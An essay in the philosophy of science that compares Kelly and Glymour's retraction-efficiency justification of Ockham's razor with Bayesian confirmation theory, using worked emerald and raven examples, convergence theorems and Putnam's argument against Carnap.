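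Kelly and Glymour think that attempts to use probability to justify preferring simple theories assume what they set out to show. Suppose that a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in ten. Give each theory a prior probability of 0.5, and divide the complex theory's share equally, so that each of its versions gets 0.05. If the data rule out nine of those versions and fit the simple theory and the tenth equally well, the simple theory ends up ten times as probable as the complex one. If we had instead given all eleven possibilities the same prior probability, the two survivors would have ended up equally probable. The simple theory's advantage therefore comes from the initial choice to divide probability equally between the theories rather than between the ways they could be true.

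Probabilities can even count against the razor. Suppose the question is whether any effect will ever appear. One person says "no" until an effect appears. Another says "yes", changes to "no" if nothing has happened by a deadline, and changes back if an effect appears later. The second person retracts once if there is no effect, never if it appears by the deadline, and twice if it appears afterwards. If those three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the average number of retractions is

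0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5,

compared with 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 for the person who follows the razor. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the razor wins by 0.4 to 0.8. Kelly concludes that an argument from average retractions would have to assume a bias toward simplicity, so he relies on worst cases.

That is reasonable for someone who has no idea how many effects there are, but less persuasive for a physicist who has good reason to expect an effect soon. The theorem shows that guessing early could lead to an extra reversal, but it doesn't show that she should avoid the risk.

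### Random methods, statistics and real science

Kelly's first theorems covered only methods that always return the same answer to the same data. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random has a better worst case than a predictable player, who can lose every time. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly proved that randomizing gives a scientist no such advantage. A scientist who repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether to state the simplest theory or suspend judgement only adds to the expected number of retractions.

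Statistical questions are harder because data rarely refute a statistical hypothesis outright. Suppose we test whether the average of some quantity is exactly zero. If it is tiny but not zero, a reliable test will almost certainly return "zero" on a moderate sample and "not zero" on a large enough one. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly call the drop in an answer's probability a "retraction in chance", so this reversal is almost one full retraction. They conjectured that their result would extend easily to simple questions like this one, but expected that for statistics in general a method could satisfy Ockham's razor only approximately.

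Kelly later worked with Konstantin Genin on the same programme. In a 2018 paper, they connected the preference for simple and falsifiable theories, the rules for revising beliefs, and success in finding the truth, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kevin Kelly* page. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, revised in June 2026, adds that researchers have since extended the approach to methods that assign probabilities to statistical hypotheses.

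Causal inference was one of the first applications. In *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012), Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argue that any method that reliably infers causes from statistical data may have to reverse its conclusions repeatedly as the sample grows. In their simulations of several causal inference programs, CPC and GES came close to the smallest possible number of retractions. PC retracted more often because of the shortcuts that make it fast.

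Schulte has applied the approach to particle physics, where conservation laws explain why certain reactions never occur. His method selects laws that permit every reaction physicists have observed and rule out as many others as possible. On the available data, these laws make the same predictions as the laws physicists adopted, including the conservation of electric charge. An extended version that can also posit unseen particles rediscovers the electron antineutrino. These are reconstructions of known results, but they show that the theory applies to actual science as well as to examples about emeralds and ravens.

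Lu (2026), in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, considers a learner who predicts a yes-or-no label for one item after another and sees the correct label after each prediction. A fixed but unknown hypothesis determines the labels. Lu asks when the learner can be sure of making only finitely many mistakes, whatever the hypothesis and the order of the items. He proves that this is possible exactly when we can put all the finite records of evidence in a single order that meets two conditions. The learner uses this order to pick the part of the evidence so far that comes earliest in it. The first condition is that records that contradict each other lead to different choices. The second is that the choice cannot keep moving earlier forever while one hypothesis is true. Every mistake moves the choice earlier, so the learner can make only finitely many. OpenAI's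 GPT models contributed substantially to the proof, and Lu has published a version that a computer can check.

In one of Lu's examples, only finitely many items have the label "yes". The learner remembers those and predicts "no" for everything else, much as one might expect no more particles than one has seen. But Lu's theorem orders pieces of evidence, not hypotheses, and he states that it neither defines simplicity nor minimizes revisions. His treatment of the case where we can list all the items shows why. If we can also list the possible hypotheses, the learner can follow the first one that fits the data, and each mistake rules out at least one hypothesis listed before the true one. The list can be in any order, even with the strangest hypotheses first. The learner can therefore be reliable without Ockham's razor, so the case for the razor depends on the value of avoiding retractions.

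### What efficiency says about tomorrow

Kelly thinks that avoiding retractions, or changes of mind, is part of pursuing the truth well, though one might suspect that it is merely convenient and has nothing to do with whether a theory is true. He and Mayo-Wilson compare science to a fighter jet chasing a target. The pilot may have to zigzag, just as scientists may have to change their minds, but a pilot who adds unnecessary loops is not pursuing the target as well as possible.

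In his 2005 paper, Kelly also argues step by step that retractions matter. Everyone agrees that it matters whether a claim is verifiable, and we can reach the truth about a verifiable claim with at most one change of mind. If being one change of mind away from the truth matters, then so does being one change away from that position, and so on for any number. This argument is weaker than it looks, since the importance can shrink at each step. But the comparison with the jet is fair, since the retractions Kelly wants to avoid are detours on the way to the truth.

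Fitzpatrick agrees that the efficiency argument is not merely pragmatic, but objects that it concerns the wrong goal. People stake their lives on scientific predictions whenever they cross a bridge or board an aircraft. A grue-like version of aerodynamics could agree with the standard theory about every flight so far but predict that planes will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly can say that adopting this theory risks an unnecessary retraction, but passengers want to know whether the plane will stay up. Salmon had made the same complaint about Popper, whose account also gave no reason to rely on a well-tested theory's next prediction.

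Anna's argument for "all green" is as good after one green emerald as after a million, because the worst case from then on is the same. The argument therefore can't explain why seeing a million should make her more confident that the next one will be green. Lu's theorem doesn't help either, because a guarantee of finitely many mistakes doesn't rule out a mistake tomorrow.

Kelly doesn't make prediction the goal because a theory can predict well and still mislead us about what will happen if we intervene. He and Mayo-Wilson give the example of an equation that accurately predicts cancer rates from the number of ashtrays but is useless for predicting the effect of banning ashtrays. This shows why scientists should want true theories as well as accurate forecasts, but it doesn't address the passengers' need for a forecast before the inquiry is over.

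Fitzpatrick considers two replies that Kelly could make. The first is that nobody has solved Hume's problem, so it is unfair to demand that Kelly justify predictions when no rival account can. Fitzpatrick responds that prediction is too central to science for an account of scientific justification to leave out. This seems right as a criticism of any claim that efficiency is the whole of justification, though it doesn't show that a better account exists. The second reply is that scientists could also assign probabilities to theories, provided that doing so helps them reach the truth efficiently. Fitzpatrick answers that such probabilities would still be justified by their usefulness in the long run, and that this would give us no more reason to trust them about tomorrow's flight.

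## Can a probability-based method meet the reliability standard?

Fitzpatrick suggested on Kelly's behalf that scientists might assign probabilities to theories if this helped them reach the truth efficiently. Kelly and Glymour had already allowed this in their 2004 chapter in Hitchcock's volume. They treat Bayesian updating as one of infinitely many methods for assigning numbers to answers, and grant that it may be as good as any other. They deny only that a high number justifies a conclusion by itself.

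### What a degree of confirmation leaves out

Kelly and Glymour infer from the premise that science aims at true answers that a scientist's justification depends on how hard the question is and how efficiently the method answers it. Their argument also depends crucially on the premise that a degree of confirmation reflects neither, since we cannot tell from its present value how many reversals may follow. They conclude that justification cannot consist in confirmation.

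A Bayesian can reject the starting point. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) holds that induction aims at "coherence under uncertainty". In support, it cites Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's 2006 proof that someone who wants accurate beliefs should expect to do best by updating with Bayes's theorem. But each person calculates that expectation using their own prior probabilities, so the proof supports the same updating rule for everyone, however strange their prior.

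The premise about reversals is more vulnerable, because a high probability limits how likely future reversals are. Suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.99. She should think there is at most a 0.02 probability that later evidence will bring this down to 0.5 or less. If such a fall occurred, the hypothesis would have at least an even chance of being false, so if the probability of a fall were above 0.02, the hypothesis would already have a probability above 0.01 of being false.

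Kelly and Glymour can answer that the 0.02 comes from the same probability function as the 0.99. If that function is badly wrong about the world, both numbers are wrong too. They want to know how many reversals are possible, and no probability short of certainty limits that number.

### Two priors for the emeralds

The emerald question shows how much depends on the prior. This time Anna and Ben each have a prior over "all green" and the hypotheses grue(t), under which emeralds are green before the t-th and blue from the t-th onwards. They accept an answer only while its probability is above 0.5.

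Anna gives "all green" a probability of 0.5 and each grue(t) a probability of 2^-(t+1), which is 1/4 for grue(1), 1/8 for grue(2) and so on. Once n emeralds have turned out green, grue(1) to grue(n) are false, and the remaining grue hypotheses have a combined prior of 2^-(n+1). By Bayes's theorem,

P(all green | n green emeralds) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 2^-(n+1)) = 1 / (1 + 2^-n).

Ben gives grue(6) a probability of 0.90 and "all green" 0.05. He divides the remaining 0.05 among the other grue hypotheses in the same proportions as Anna does.

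| Green emeralds so far | Anna: "all green" | Ben: "all green" | Ben: grue(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

Anna and Ben both obey the laws of probability, and both are logically reliable, because a blue emerald would settle the question at once, and if none ever appears, the combined probability of the surviving grue hypotheses shrinks to zero. But Ben may have to retract twice, and Anna at most once.

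After five green emeralds, Anna and Ben can each say that the evidence has confirmed their answer, both incrementally and absolutely, even though Anna expects the sixth to be green and Ben expects it to be blue. Coherence is not enough to choose between their answers or to make a method efficient.

Ben can't discover the problem by consulting his own probabilities either. By his prior, his method will make 0.10 retractions on average and Anna's will make 0.92. By Anna's prior, hers will make 0.25 and his will make 1.00. A Bayesian who accepts every coherent prior has no ground for criticizing Ben. Maher can criticize him because Ben's probabilities don't match what Maher calls inductive probability. Maher and Kelly would both side with Anna, Maher because of what "probable" means and Kelly because of the retraction that Ben risks.

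Kelly and Glymour count a retraction whenever a probability falls from a high value to a low one, say from above 0.9 to below 0.1. By this count, someone who only reports probabilities and has no acceptance rule can still retract, and they call such hedging "a red herring". Anna's probability for "all green" passes 0.9 at the fourth green emerald, and a blue one then sends it to zero. Ben's probabilities can fall this way twice, first for grue(6) and then for "all green". More cautious hedging would not prevent such falls, since anyone whose probability approaches one when all emeralds are green must pass 0.9 eventually.

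The prior also determines the result of Bayesian arguments for simplicity, as it did with the complex theory that could be true in ten ways. Kelly and Glymour show that the bias toward the simple theory becomes infinite if the complex theory has an adjustable quantity and a Bayesian spreads its probability smoothly over all possible values, because each value then has a probability of zero. A simple theory that implies the data wins with any prior above zero, even if one version of its rival fits equally well. If the Bayesian gives the simple theory a prior of zero too, the complex theory wins before any data arrive.

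The best Bayesian reply is to admit the bias and ask for a good reason to adopt it, which Kelly and Glymour's own argument could provide. A scientist who wants to avoid needless retractions can choose a prior that gives "all green" a probability of at least one half, as Anna does, and then update by Bayes's theorem.

### Convergence with probability one

Bayesians have long answered worries about the prior with theorems on convergence to the truth. In a standard version, a person with a prior P considers a hypothesis H about an endless sequence of observations. The theorem states that

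P(the probability of H approaches 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false) = 1.

This is weaker than logical reliability, because the "= 1" outside the brackets is a probability under that person's own prior. The theorem therefore permits failure in any set of worlds to which the prior assigns probability zero, even if the background knowledge allows them. This makes no difference for the emeralds, because Anna and Ben give every world a positive probability.

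With Carnap's rule it makes a great difference. For λ = 2 and γ = 1/2, the probability that the first n ravens are all black is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

This approaches zero, so the rule always gives zero probability to the law that every raven is black. Someone who uses the rule is certain they will converge to the truth about the law, because they are certain it is false. If the law is true, they never find out, although the bold ornithologist gets it right. The rule does well at predicting the next raven, since in the all-black world its probability that the next raven will be black approaches one.

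The remedy is to give the law a positive prior probability. If a scientist sets it at 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 as Carnap's rule directs, the law's probability after n black ravens is (n + 1)/(n + 10). It passes one half at the ninth raven and reaches 0.91 at the ninetieth. So a Bayesian can meet the reliability standard here, but only by choosing a prior that makes success possible.

Gordon Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) argues that the convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesianism as an account of rationality, according to its abstract on PhilArchive. Belot charges Bayesians with immodesty because they must be certain of eventually reaching the truth, even when there are possible worlds in which they would not.

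In *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) trace this dispute to countable additivity, the assumption that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, someone could give "all green" a probability of 0.5, give the claim that some grue hypothesis is true 0.5 as well, and give each particular grue(t) zero. Each green emerald would then rule out a hypothesis that already had probability zero, so "all green" would stay at 0.5 no matter how many were observed.

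Countable additivity forbids this prior because it forces the combined probability of the later grue hypotheses to shrink as t grows, so a long run of green counts against a change. This is already an assumption about the world, though a mild one. Khan and colleagues report that Cory Juhl and Kelly therefore described countable additivity in 1994 as "a powerful axiom for scientific realism" rather than a technical convenience.

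A Bayesian who gives up countable additivity can avoid the immodesty, but loses the general guarantee of convergence. Michael Nielsen published a theorem in 2021 stating that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a strong form of convergence. Khan and colleagues disprove it by constructing a probability function that meets both conditions and converges to the truth with probability one, but not in the strong sense. They also prove that some functions without countable additivity do converge in the strong sense. So the axiom isn't necessary for learning, but without it one has to check whether the particular prior converges.

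The strong form, called almost-uniform convergence, bears on James's remark that no bell tolls when science reaches the truth. The worlds in which the first blue emerald comes after the twentieth have a combined prior probability of less than one in two million. If Anna sets them aside, then in every remaining world her probability for "all green" is within one in a million of the truth after twenty emeralds. She therefore has a signal of sorts that she is close to the truth, but her only assurance that it is reliable comes from her own prior.

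### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Reserving probability for one law about ravens is easy, but Hilary Putnam asked whether a single inductive method could do this for every pattern a computer could generate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents Putnam's argument as a conflict between two requirements. The method should eventually predict any computable sequence correctly, and it should be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it.

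No computable method that gives probabilities for whether the next observation will be 0 or 1 can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any such method, we can build a sequence by computing the method's probabilities at each step and choosing an outcome to which it gives no more than one half. This sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never comes to predict it correctly.

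Carnap's rule with λ = 2 and γ = 1/2 fails on a simple sequence of 0s and 1s. Suppose each outcome is the one to which the rule gives the lower probability, with ties broken in favour of 1. The rule starts by giving each outcome 1/2, so the first is 1. It then gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so the next is 0. That restores the tie, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The rule's probabilities settle near one half because it counts how often each outcome has occurred and ignores the order. In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, John Norton uses the same pattern, "day, night, day, night", as a case in which ordinary generalization succeeds almost at once.

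With a better prior, a scientist can learn this sequence and many others. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed spreading probability over all the computable ways of generating data. Whichever one actually generates the data, the method's predictions converge to the correct probabilities, except in cases that have probability zero under that process, not merely under the scientist's prior. For computable sequences that involve no chance, there are no exceptions. However, the method itself is not computable.

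Putnam's argument defeats Carnap's hope for one formal method for every subject. But it applies to any computable prediction method, whether or not it obeys the laws of probability, so it does not favour learning theory over Bayesianism. Kelly and Glymour are less exposed to it only because they look for a good method for each question rather than a universal one.

In a 1993 paper on when Bayesian methods are reliable, Juhl proved that for any solvable question of a general type, some prior yields a Bayesian method that solves it, though other priors fail. He also proved that this no longer holds if the scientist is limited to computable methods. Kelly and Glymour describe questions on which a computable method can reach the truth only if it sometimes returns an answer that the data have already refuted, because always checking answers for consistency with the data would keep it from ever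 settling on one. A strict Bayesian is not allowed to return such an answer, since a refuted hypothesis has a probability of zero.

This is the strongest evidence that insisting on coherence can hinder the search for truth. Bayesians can reply that coherence is an ideal for reasoners with unlimited powers of calculation, and that real scientists should approximate it. But then they need a reason to think that approximating the ideal is the best way for a limited reasoner to find the truth, which is the kind of question learning theorists study.

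### What the long run allows today

Bayesians object in turn that a guarantee about the limit permits any opinion now, such as that of the ornithologist who holds out for a thousand black ravens. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the Bayesian theorems. If Ben had put his 0.90 on grue(1,000,006), he would have been confidently wrong for about a million emeralds and would still have converged.

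Some Bayesians reply that people with different priors eventually come to agree, as Anna and Ben do after six green emeralds. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) identifies data sequences on which this is certain to happen. If the data obey every statistical law of a certain computable kind that a probability function implies, its predictions will merge with those of every computable probability function that started sufficiently close to it. But this kind of agreement also comes only in the end, and only among people whose priors were close enough to begin with.

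Kelly and Glymour answer the counter-charge by counting retractions. This rules out Ben's method today, but not everything a sensible person would want to exclude. Suppose Clara gives "all green" 0.50 and grue(6) 0.49, and divides the remaining 0.01 as Ben divided his 0.05. She accepts "all green" from the first green emerald on, and like Anna she never risks more than one retraction. Yet after five green emeralds, her probability that the sixth will be green is only 0.51, while Anna's is 0.98.

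The airline passengers in Fitzpatrick's objection would board on one of the two forecasts, Anna's or Clara's, and stay home on the other. Anna and Clara are both efficient, so the passengers cannot use efficiency to choose between them. Maher at least has a reason to prefer Anna's forecast, because nothing in the evidence corresponds to Clara's special attention to the sixth emerald. He would still have to explain why a probability that respects the evidence in this sense is a good guide to what will happen.

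### Assumptions on both sides

Norton thinks the laws of probability contribute less to such judgements than Bayesians suppose. His example comes from Carnap, who at first gave equal probability to every complete description of which individuals have a property. With three individuals there are eight descriptions, each with a probability of 1/8. Learning that the first two have the property leaves two descriptions, so the probability that the third has it is 1/2. Carnap then changed the probabilities to favour descriptions in which the individuals resemble one another, and his rule with λ = 2 gives 3/4 instead. The laws of probability allow both assignments, so the inference from observed cases to new ones comes from the added assumption that individuals tend to be alike.

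In Norton's view, the reliability approach makes rules of inference depend on the world in a similar way. With enough ingenuity, one can imagine, for any rule, a world in which it helps and another in which it does harm. Generalizing from past cases works for day and night, has limited success with the weather and fails on a fair roulette wheel. Norton counts Kelly and Glymour among those who deny that there is a single logic of induction, and he agrees. But he thinks the facts of the subject matter license an inference, while they look to how the method performs on a question.

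Sterkenburg describes a common Bayesian position that concedes much of this. On this view, the prior expresses a person's assumptions about the world, nothing justifies those assumptions absolutely, and the laws of probability show only how to reason from them. The assumptions must be restrictive, since a prior that suits some circumstances will be inadequate in others.

In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) defends a parallel view of methods without priors. A learner chooses a set of candidate rules for sorting items into two classes, then picks one after seeing a sample of correctly labelled items. If the set is simple enough in a precise sense, we can calculate in advance a sample size after which the learner will very probably pick a rule almost as accurate as the best in the set. This guarantees more than convergence in the limit, because the learner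 knows how large a sample is enough. But the chosen rule will still be poor if every rule in the set is poor. The guarantee also requires the sample and all later cases to come independently from one unchanging source, so it doesn't cover a world in which emeralds change colour on a certain date.

Kelly and Glymour's guarantees depend on which worlds the background knowledge allows, just as a Bayesian's success depends on which possibilities the prior gives weight to. Kelly and Glymour accept that personal interests help select the question, but hold that once it is chosen, there is an objective fact about which methods answer it efficiently. A Bayesian can likewise hold that there is an objective fact about what follows from a prior.

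The two kinds of assumption still differ in strength. We can apply learning theory to the emeralds with only a list of possible worlds, but to get Anna's 0.98 we also have to assign probabilities to those worlds. Sometimes science supplies the probabilities, as when quantum mechanics gives the chance that an atom will decay within an hour, and Norton agrees that our degrees of belief should then match the chances. But he also describes physical systems whose laws allow several futures and assign them no probabilities. Anyone who calls one of those futures twice as likely as another claims to know more than the laws provide. Kelly and Glymour's method can start from the list of possible worlds in such a case, while a Bayesian has to add probabilities that the physics doesn't supply.
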